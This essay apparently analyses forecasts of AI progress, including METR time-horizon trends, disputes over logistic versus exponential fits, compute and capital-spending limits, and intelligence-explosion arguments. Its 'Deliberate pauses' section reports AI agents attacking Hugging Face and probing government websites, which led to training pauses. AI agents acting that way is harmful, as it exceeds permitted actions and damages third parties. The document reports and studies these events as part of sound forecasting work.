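Mathematics and programming partly resemble games because a computer can compare a numerical answer with the correct one, verify a proof written in a formal language, or run a program against tests. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model that it trained by rewarding correct answers, without giving it worked examples to copy at that stage. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

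Unlike AlphaGo Zero, R1-Zero started from a model already trained on a vast amount of human text, and researchers disagreed about how far further training on problems with checkable answers could extend that model's abilities. When a 2025 study led by Yang Yue gave models up to hundreds of attempts at each problem, the original models solved more problems than the versions with this further training, which suggests that the training had mostly made existing abilities more reliable. But researchers at Nvidia trained a model for longer and found problems that it could solve and the original could not. Both studies used models that are small by current standards, so neither settles what the largest models can learn this way.

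Much other work can't be scored quickly and exactly. A business plan may take years to succeed or fail, and two good editors may disagree about an essay. A robot or a self-driving car also can't replay the real world billions of times. Transformer points out that Waymo's cars needed many orders of magnitude more practice than the 20 hours or so a teenager needs to learn to drive.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that AI has improved faster on checkable tasks but has also improved on others. DeepSeek's finished model, R1, scored 79.8% on the mathematics competition, compared with 39.2% for its earlier model, V3. On a test of general writing and advice, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, R1 won 87.6% of the time, compared with 70.0% for V3. The odds of success rose sixfold in mathematics and threefold in writing. The writing result is less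 reliable, because an AI judge may reward a style that people don't value, and DeepSeek had also trained R1 on judgments of quality.

Passing a check can also overstate the quality of work. In August 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 programming tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the automated tests in 38% of cases, but none of it was ready to use as submitted, because of faults such as missing documentation and poor code quality. The GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues offers similar evidence for 2026, since AI increased the amount of code written far more than the number of finished releases. There is no common scale for checkable and uncheckable work, so these comparisons can't show how large the difference is.

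### When AI passes the human record

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, applies the human-frontier argument to AI research in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). It considers a future in which AI systems improve AI software and each improvement speeds up the next, and it identifies two ways in which running out of human knowledge would slow this process.

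First, better training data would be harder to get. Companies now improve their data largely by drawing on what experts already know, for instance by paying former bankers to build financial models as examples. Once AI surpassed the best experts, they could no longer supply better examples than its own. AI would have to write better examples than any it had seen, either by thinking longer about each one or by setting itself problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Forethought thinks this is possible but slower, and notes that human experts already build some training exercises that take models past human level.

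Forethought calls the second problem a paradigm tax. Today's models learned about the transformer, the network design they are built on, from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs. When an AI system invents a replacement, no such record will exist. Adding a paper about the new design to the training data would help only a little, because current models need many varied examples to learn something well. AI could therefore match human researchers on techniques with a large written record but fall behind them on techniques it had discovered itself. Developers could generate millions of practice examples or find ways for models to learn from fewer, but either would take time and computing power.

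Forethought concludes that these two problems would slow AI progress without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose three successive advances would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, and each is still quicker than the one before. Forethought would be surprised if the two problems together more than doubled the total time. It also observes that training data in many areas is already close to the best human level. If progress in those areas has not slowed, which Forethought considers plausible, the effect is probably small.

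The conclusion depends on the delay factor being about the same at every stage. If it instead grew as AI moved further from anything people had written, the acceleration could disappear. In the example, delay factors of 1, 1.5 and 2.25 for the first, second and third advances would make each take 12 months. AlphaGo Zero does not settle which assumption is right, because the rules of Go made its games as easy to score at the end of training as at the beginning. The same may not be true of research, where experiments on more advanced systems may cost more and their results may be harder to judge.

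Forethought's conclusion also covers only the period after AI can do AI research as well as people. Forethought accepts that data shortages could significantly delay that point, because there are far fewer records of good judgment about which experiments to run than there are of code, and training on checkable tasks has so far improved other skills only to a limited extent. It also does not rule out that a shortage of computing power could stop the acceleration even if a shortage of data did not.

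## The dispute over a slowdown in the length of tasks AI can do

Forecasters who expect AI to match human researchers within a few years often rely on METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task AI models can complete. In 2025 METR found that the time horizons of the best models were growing exponentially. In February 2026 three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that this growth had already passed its inflection point. Eleven days after their paper's date, METR published a time horizon more than twice as long as the ceiling their curve implied. By then METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the best models, which makes any later slowdown difficult to detect.

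### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Most are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds, and the longest take up to 30 hours. The researchers timed experienced professionals on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean (an average taken on a logarithmic scale) of the times from successful attempts. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the results.

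For each model, METR fits the curve

chance of success = *σ*(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. The horizon at 80% success is four to six times shorter than *h*. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore completes 24-minute tasks about 80% of the time and, because the formula is symmetric, ten-hour tasks about 20% of the time. This S-shaped curve describes one model's success on tasks of different lengths, while the dispute is about a different S-curve, which shows how horizons grow over time.

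METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, which represents exponential growth. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019 (95% interval of 166 to 240 days), from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

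METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says METR chose an exponential because it fitted the data much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola did. METR rejects the logistic curve because it has seen no sign of slowing, and without one nobody can estimate the curve's ceiling. Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) criticises other parts of the method but points out that METR estimates the horizons without using release dates. METR's formula therefore doesn't build exponential growth into the results.

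### A logistic curve with a ceiling of a few hours

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. They found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. The logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, so the typical error was about 5 minutes for the logistic and 18 minutes for the exponential.

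That result depends on scoring the curves in minutes. If a curve gives GPT-2 a horizon of two minutes, which is 60 times too long, the squared error is about 4. If it puts GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes 10% too low, the squared error is about 188. In logarithms, which measure errors as ratios, the squared error for GPT-2 is about 1,500 times the one for GPT-5. A score in minutes therefore mostly measures how well a curve fits the last few models, and a curve with three adjustable parameters can fit those closely.

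In exchange for that fit, the logistic curve makes enormous proportional errors on older models. A logistic curve that has its inflection in June 2025 and runs close to the other 2025 values gives GPT-4, from March 2023, a horizon of well under a minute, while METR's data put it at about four minutes. The same curve gives GPT-2 about a thousandth of a second or less. METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, where proportional errors matter, and Ge and colleagues report that METR's line accounts for 98% of the variation in those logarithms. They concede that comparing the two curves by squared error in minutes isn't fair.

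The curve's ceiling is easier to test. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, here June 2025, so doubling the horizon at that date gives the approximate ceiling. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 (April) and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 (July), which put the ceiling between about 3.1 and 3.7 hours.

METR changed its tasks in January 2026, and the new set gives longer horizons. GPT-5 went from 137 minutes to 214. If the ceiling rises in the same proportion, it becomes roughly 5 to 6 hours:

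| | Original tasks, hours | 2026 tasks, hours |
|---|---|---|
| Implied ceiling | 3.1–3.7 | about 5–6 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | nearly 5 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | | about 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | | at least 16 |

METR's interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, so even its lower end is above the ceiling. The Claude Opus 4.5 result is also a problem for Ge and colleagues, because METR published it on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on their paper. On the original tasks, that result was already above the ceiling of a curve fitted to models up to November.

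*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the paper by Ge and colleagues first among its examples of people seeing S-curves too early, ahead of the solar forecasts. That is a little harsh, since Ge and colleagues wrote that they were not offering a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile. But they also argued that the data did not support exponential growth even over short periods, and they plotted a projection that levels off before 2029. When the paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, its title had changed from a question to an assertion, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, although they still wrote in the abstract that they were not offering a rigorous forecast.

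METR's long-run exponential trend was also wrong, in the other direction. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR describes a forecast she made in January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She forecast 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and gave an 80% chance that the figure would be above 15. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

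### Base ability times reasoning ability

Ge and colleagues' second model is more interesting, because it has a mechanism. Since OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, companies have trained models to reason at length before they answer. The second model treats this as a separate technology that multiplies what the underlying model can do:

horizon = *c* × base ability × (1 + *g* × reasoning ability)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow a logistic curve over time, and reasoning ability is zero for models without reasoning training. The terms *c* and *g* are constants. The fit put the inflection point at 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning ability. On this view, scaling up models and data drove the early growth. Gains from scaling began to slow in 2024, but reasoning had by then improved enough to keep the total rising. Growth would slow after mid-2026 unless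 researchers found another equally valuable source of improvement.

Ge and colleagues also prove a general result about products of logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Suppose three technologies each add 40 percentage points to the annual growth rate (with continuous compounding). The product grows at 120% a year at first, at about 80% once the first technology has levelled off, then at 40%, and finally hardly at all. A series of technologies can therefore look like one long exponential, because growth from each new technology masks the levelling off of the last.

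In the simplified version of the model used for the proof, growth can only slow down, because the logarithm of a logistic curve bends downwards everywhere, and so does any sum of such logarithms. METR's time horizons grew faster after 2024 than before. The fitted model can reproduce this because of the "1 +" in its formula, which lets reasoning contribute nothing at first and then a lot. In the fitted model, growth speeds up only when a new technology arrives, and the model can't predict when one will.

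The claim that lasting growth needs new breakthroughs is plausible. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the airspeed record in the same way. Propellers gave way to jets and then to ramjets, and each technology levelled off before the next replaced it. The record stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, when nobody wanted to pay for another replacement. Someone who correctly noticed that propellers were reaching their limit would have been wrong to conclude that aircraft were too. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how often replacements arrive, which Ge and colleagues leave to experts in the field.

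Results from early 2026 are weaker evidence against the second model than against the simple logistic, because the second model's projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. Both projections were probably too low by then. If GPT-5.1 Codex Max's horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes doubled every seven months, it would reach between five and six hours in July, or roughly nine hours on the 2026 tasks, but Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February. Testing the predicted levelling off after July requires later data.

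A post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, also predicted that the faster growth would end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. A company can multiply a small share by moving money from elsewhere, but once the share is large, spending on reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The predicted date therefore depends on that share, which companies could report.

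### Scoring curves on models they haven't seen

Ge and colleagues judged their curves on the data used to fit them, which favours flexible curves. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) instead judged curves by how well they predicted later models' results. For METR's horizons, Epoch AI first fitted the curves to models up to January 2024 and compared the predictions with later models' results. It then added the next model to the data, refitted the curves, and repeated the process to the end of the record. The main score was the average error of predictions up to six months ahead.

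The study compared eight curves on four measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. All but the WeirdML index showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Because Epoch AI used the logarithm of METR's horizon, a straight line on that measure means the horizon is growing exponentially, and acceleration means it is growing faster than exponentially.

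The best predictor on those three measures was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate.

None of the eight curves has a ceiling, and five of them can only speed up or stay straight, so the study doesn't directly test the logistic. However, two of the curves allow the slope to change in either direction. A marked slowdown by early 2026 could have shown up in those two as a flatter second line, but the second line was steeper.

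Epoch AI and the Pennsylvania researchers agree that the main event of 2024 was the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI found that growth became faster and had stayed faster up to April 2026. That result can't show how long reasoning will keep producing gains, and two straight lines would also best describe the second model's curve until it began to bend.

The WeirdML results are some evidence that the acceleration is narrow. Models taking those tests get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in their recent training. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in that trend.

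### What METR's numbers can't show

METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its 2026 tasks, because few of the tasks are that long. The January revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR measured human times for only five of them, and the rest rely on estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the enlarged set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solve almost all of it.

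Saturation makes the results depend on modelling choices that used to matter little. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a curve-fitting mistake. Correcting it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. Saturation could also produce a false slowdown. If measured horizons had stopped rising in the summer of 2026, METR could not have told whether the models had stopped improving or the tasks had become too easy to measure further improvement.

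The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data while allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move all the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raises them by 28% to 47%. An error that moved all the horizons by the same factor wouldn't make the logistic curve fit the later results any better, because it would move the curve's ceiling along with those results. An error that grew with task length could change the trend. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger programmers, their times would understate how long those tasks take most people. This can't be tested with the public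 data.

Nguyen and Fithian found that multiplying the horizon by a given factor is harder at some task lengths than at others. They estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with its length, instead of assuming that it rises linearly with the logarithm of length. Difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes and rises steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result means that some of the doublings in 2023 and 2024 required little extra ability. Later doublings required more, which makes a recent slowdown in ability less likely.

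Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale of AI capability has equal steps, so neither "exponential" nor "slowing" describes capability itself. For example, the logistic fit has an inflection point in June 2025 on a chart in hours but none on a logarithmic chart, where it bends downwards from the start. Lewis is right about capability in general, but a forecast that models will complete month-long software tasks by a given year is still either true or false, and the claim that software tasks had a ceiling of a few hours on their length was also testable.

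### Readings from November 2026

On 20 November METR published new results, which add much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on work that needs judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The tasks that need judgment are new, so there is no long record to show whether progress on them is slowing.

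METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic with access to unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. It warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't verify much of this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's reason was to protect trade secrets.

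The acceleration is less clear in publicly released models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), accepts that released models alone could show a single jump at Mythos with the same rate of progress before and after, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. OpenAI's figures show a smaller change. On its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 a year since late 2024, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

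The best evidence for slower progress comes from work inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR measures how long tasks take people who are new to the code. In one of METR's own tests, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as people who already knew the code. That probably doesn't explain all of a 33-fold gap, and the rest may come from real work being messier than tasks written for a test.

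In September, Naam interpreted OpenAI's first monthly figures, which covered January to July, as flat. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports gains that make this interpretation harder to defend. Between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

METR's formula turns those percentages into rough horizons if we treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

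| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| Length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At 50% success, the horizon doubles about every five months, close to METR's recent trend, but at 80% it hardly changes, and the October value matches Naam's. The same data can support either side, depending on the success rate. Agents became much better at long tasks they used to fail, while their reliability on short ones may have barely improved. The 80% figures are less reliable than the 50% figures because they extrapolate far below the two groups. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give agents as the models improved. If they now give them harder ones, the figures understate progress.

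### Expecting a trend to last as long again

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander says the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. For people who don't claim to understand this, he proposes defaulting to Lindy's law, which is to expect a trend to last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, so the default prediction in 2026 was another seven years. He puts the chance that this era ends within two years at 22%.

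The 22% follows from one assumption, that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. Let *u* be the fraction of its life that has already passed, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If seven years have passed, the whole life is 7 ÷ *u* years. The trend ends within two more years if 7 ÷ *u* is less than 9, which means that *u* is greater than 7/9. The chance of that is

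1 − 7/9 = 2/9 = 2 ÷ (7 + 2) ≈ 22%

A trend that has lasted *t* years has a probability of *x* ÷ (*t* + *x*) of ending within the next *x* years. That probability is one half when *x* = *t*, so the median for this seven-year trend is another seven years, but the middle 90% of outcomes runs from about four months to 133 years.

Even the 22% depends on how we read "as long again". Alexander says that a process will on average continue for as long as it already has, but under the assumption above, seven years is the median remaining time and the mean is infinite. If we want the mean to be seven years instead, the natural choice is a steeper Pareto distribution, in which the chance of surviving *x* more years is (*t* ÷ (*t* + *x*))². The chance of ending within two years is then 1 − (7/9)², or 40%. Alexander himself wonders what it would mean for AI trends to follow a Pareto distribution.

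The start date makes even more difference. Counting from 2017, when Alexander dates the first GPT model, gives an 18% chance that the trend will end within two years. Counting from September 2024, when o1 appeared and growth sped up, gives 55%, because that faster trend was about 20 months old when he wrote in May 2026. These are the chances of different events. AI could return to its slower growth of 2019–2023, which would end the newer trend but not the older one.

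People also don't come across trends at random moments, because a trend has to last a while before a chart of it becomes famous. METR published its chart in March 2025. If people could only have started asking when the trend would end after that, the moment they ask is random only within the period from March 2025 to the trend's end, so the trend's age should be counted from March 2025. By May 2026 that was 14 months, which gives a 63% chance of the trend ending within the next two years. This estimate is too pessimistic, because it ignores six years of steady growth before the chart appeared, but it shows how strongly the answer depends on the date from which we count, an assumption that nobody can check.

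Where records of similar trends exist, they can replace the rule. In 2003, when processor speed had been growing rapidly for 17 years, the rule gave an 11% chance that this would end within two years, and it ended almost at once. The spells of very fast economic growth that Pritchett and Summers studied also fit the rule badly. Half of those that reached the eight-year cutoff had ended by the ninth year, though the rule gives only an 11% chance of that. The sample is small and the cutoff may distort it, but it suggests that very fast growth in a country doesn't become less likely to end the longer it lasts.

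Forecasters know a good deal about what drives the AI trend, including how much computing power companies have ordered and what it costs. Alexander offers his rule only to people who treat AI as a black box. He notes that those who model its inputs think the current pace of scaling can continue for another few years.

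## Whether AI belongs with the cases that slowed

Past slowdowns are a guide to AI only if whatever ended fast growth in the past could also end it in AI. The main cases compare as follows:

| Case | What grew | Why it slowed | Visible beforehand? | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Output | Too few workers for new machines, or wasted investment | Yes, in unfilled jobs by 1970 | Textbooks decades late |
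| Japan, about 1970 | Output per head | Less left to copy, then the oil shock | Partly, in the income gap | Too high |
| Japan, about 1992 | Output per head | Financial crash | Not in the income gap | Too high |
| Singapore | Output | Inputs that could not double again | Yes | Right direction, too pessimistic |
| China | Output per head | Disputed | Partly | Extrapolation too high, simple regression too low |
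| Processors | Speed | Heat | Yes, from physics | Some engineers right, industry roadmap too high |
| Solar power | Yearly installations | Chinese policy, low midday prices | About a year ahead | Too low for years, then too high |
| American computer boom | Output per hour | Firms had made the big changes | Hardly | Years late |
| Large companies | Sales | Full markets, limits of management | Yes, from company size | Too low for OpenAI so far |
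| Chess engines | Ratings | No sharp slowdown at human level | | |
| AI | Length of tasks | No confirmed slowdown | | Predicted ceiling too low |

Forecasters mostly expected fast-growing economies to keep up their pace for too long, and expected solar power and AI to level off too soon. Assuming that trends continue would have failed for Japan, but the opposite assumption would have failed for solar power in almost any year before 2026. The best warnings came from people who identified a limit and measured how far away it was, as Gelsinger did with heat.

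The rows also overlap. Japan and China probably both slowed because they were catching up with richer economies, so a forecaster who treats them as independent evidence for a slowdown counts one mechanism twice. It makes more sense to ask of each cause whether it applies to AI's capability and to its economic impact.

### Base effects, copying, ceilings and luck

AI capability shows no base effect so far. The best models have gained points on the Epoch index at a steady or rising pace, and METR's time horizons have grown by more hours as they have lengthened. Revenue may have begun to show a base effect in 2026. In the wider economy, a base effect would reduce AI's contribution to growth only slowly. If AI added $300 billion of output every year to a $30 trillion economy, it would contribute one percentage point of growth at first and 0.75 points once the economy had reached $40 trillion.

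The end of catch-up growth is more likely to slow AI's economic impact than its capability. Chess and Go programs didn't slow to the pace of human improvement when they passed the best players, though this may not carry over to most work, which lacks the exact scores that games have. Firms that adopt AI late mostly copy uses that others have already tried, so growth from copying will fade as fewer firms are left to adopt AI.

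Economic impact also has firmer limits than AI capability does. No more than 100% of firms can use AI, and AI companies can't earn more than their customers can spend, but nobody knows of a maximum length for the tasks that AI can do. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, argues that limits in finite systems typically turn accelerating growth into an S-curve, but that nobody knows when this will happen to AI research.

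An estimated ceiling may also apply to only one way of using a technology. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calculated how much larger computing budgets improve models that write programs. Raising the budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of programs that passed their tests from about 65% to 75%, and a trillion dollars would apparently have raised it only to 90%. But CSET pointed out that users had already beaten those figures by applying existing models more inventively.

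Regression to the mean applies to growth in both AI capability and company revenue, but it should be stronger for revenue, because last year's sales growth is a poor guide to next year's. METR's measure of AI capability doubled every 207 days from 2019 to 2025 but every 89 days from 2024, or 1.8 and 4.1 times a year. Giving the two rates equal weight implies 2.9 doublings a year, or one every 125 days, which is still more than sevenfold annual growth.

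### Computing power and the money behind it

AI's dependence on inputs is its closest resemblance to the cases that slowed. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year and spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, which together roughly account for the fourfold yearly growth in computing power used for training. Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year. Multiplying the three factors gives elevenfold yearly growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If spending stopped growing but the other two trends continued, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year.

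CSET reported early signs that growth in training compute was slowing, but Genewein and colleagues describe that growth as steady over the past decade. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that little public data on the training compute of new models has been available since 2024. Capital spending is easier to follow, because large listed companies have to report it.

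Many of the data centres that AI runs on are built by Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google. The Financial Times put their combined capital spending at about $410 billion in 2025. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports that after the first quarter of 2026 they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, and that by October the planned range was $720 billion to $740 billion. He thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that Bank of America expects as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, though that estimate may cover more companies.

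| Year | Capital spending, $ billion | Growth | Added, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 250 | | |
| 2025 | 410 | 64% | 160 |
| 2026, planned | 730 | 78% | 320 |
| 2027, Fitzgerald | 1,000 | 37% | 270 |
| 2027, Bank of America's upper figure | 1,163 | 59% | 433 |

The sources count leases differently, so the growth rates are approximate. But both forecasts for 2027 imply slower percentage growth than in 2026, and Fitzgerald's also implies a smaller increase in dollars.

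The companies are also using up the cash that paid for the earlier growth. Their capital spending rose from 64% of operating cash in the first nine months of 2025 to 99.7% in the same months of 2026, according to the Turkish-language report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Spending grew 93% over that year, while operating cash grew only 24%. The Soviet Union also raised investment faster than income for decades, until it could not raise investment's share of income much further. Unlike the Soviet Union, the four companies can raise money from outside investors. They and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months, and Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of borrowing in 2027, according to LaC News24.

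Investors may not be willing to pay for this indefinitely. The four companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after their October results, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* (2026). Alphabet accounted for about $500 billion of that, although investors were also worried about weak growth in its search business (Chittum, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, 2026). A sudden stop in 2027 still looks unlikely. Alphabet reported $924 billion of future purchase commitments, according to Fitzgerald, and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" next year.

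If the four companies' spending kept growing 78% a year, though, it would pass $7 trillion in 2030, or about 6% of world output in 2025. By 2034 it would be more than half of 2025 output. So growth in spending has to slow by the early 2030s, unless AI makes the world economy grow much faster.

Chips and electricity could limit growth sooner than money does. Chittum reports that Microsoft still has more demand than it can supply, and that late deliveries of computing capacity from other companies held down its spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power is growing 3.3-fold a year. If computing power per watt improves 1.5-fold a year, electricity use has to grow 2.2-fold a year. Data centres that draw 20 gigawatts today would then need about 1,000 gigawatts in five years, roughly twice the average electricity use of the United States. Local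 opposition is another obstacle, and Cunningham and colleagues report that it stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### What slower growth in computing would do

A limit on computing power would slow capability more than it first appears if researchers also need computing power to find better algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that they do. In their model, a system's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. To keep improving algorithms at a steady rate, they need steadily growing computing power for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues derive a simple rule:

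future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

Growth here means doublings per year. If computing power doubles half as often, so does the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending projections from 2025, in which computing power grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly. AI would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it would get there seven years later than the trend suggests. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them must come after the slowdown begins.

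We can also apply the rule to the growth factors from Genewein and colleagues. With flat spending, computing power would grow 1.5-fold a year instead of 3.75-fold, or 0.58 doublings a year instead of 1.91. A time horizon that now doubles every four months would then double every 13 months. Algorithmic progress would slow from threefold to 1.4-fold a year, so effective compute would grow 2.1-fold a year instead of the 4.5-fold calculated earlier.

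As a partial test, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in one family share nearly the same algorithms, so differences in their time horizons should come mostly from training compute. On logarithmic scales, the relationship between compute and time horizon was close to a straight line, as the theory requires, but it flattened somewhat for the largest models. If that flattening is real, a slowdown in computing would delay one-week time horizons by seven years instead of two.

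The assumption that only computing power improves algorithms makes little difference. If researchers' work also counts and their numbers keep growing at the old rate, halving the growth of computing power would reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. A more serious problem is that reasoning training has probably made time horizons double faster since 2024, with little sign that total computing power grew proportionally faster. The rule can't predict another such advance, so its dates are best read as forecasts that assume there won't be one.

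The effect on AI's economic impact would be smaller at first, because existing abilities would keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues assume that better hardware and algorithms alone cut the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work fourfold a year. Work that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $250,000 in six years. If progress in algorithms slowed as Whitfill and colleagues expect, the cost would fall only 2.1-fold a year, to about $12 million after six years. Even this slower decline would make many more uses affordable, so revenue and productivity could keep growing for years after the best models stopped improving quickly.

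### Deliberate pauses

None of the historical slowdowns happened because the people responsible for the growth thought it was dangerous. But AI companies have already paused for that reason. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it stopped part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. The Associated Press reported that in September OpenAI paused training of its latest models after agents had probed American government websites.

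Short pauses make little difference to a fast trend. If time horizons double every four months, a two-week pause leaves them about 8% shorter than they would otherwise have been, and a six-month pause leaves them about 65% shorter. If growth then resumes at its old rate, the pause has lowered capability but not its long-run growth rate. Growth may be faster for a while after the pause, because companies keep installing chips while training is paused. A forecaster looking only at capability figures could mistake the pause for a technical limit and the recovery for a breakthrough.

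Repeatedly imposing and lifting restrictions on AI could also produce a steady trend. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a Forethought report, compare this with the pandemic. Many countries imposed restrictions when infections rose and lifted them when infections fell, which kept the spread of the virus roughly constant for long periods. If people restrict AI when its progress frightens them and ease off when it disappoints them, capability could grow exponentially for years even though the technology would otherwise speed up or stall.

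How likely this is depends on how many serious incidents occur and on whether companies and governments trust their rivals to stop too, so we can't estimate it from past growth rates. Fitzgerald's trillion-dollar forecast for 2027 is conditional on nobody seriously slowing the AI market.

### A class in which growth sped up

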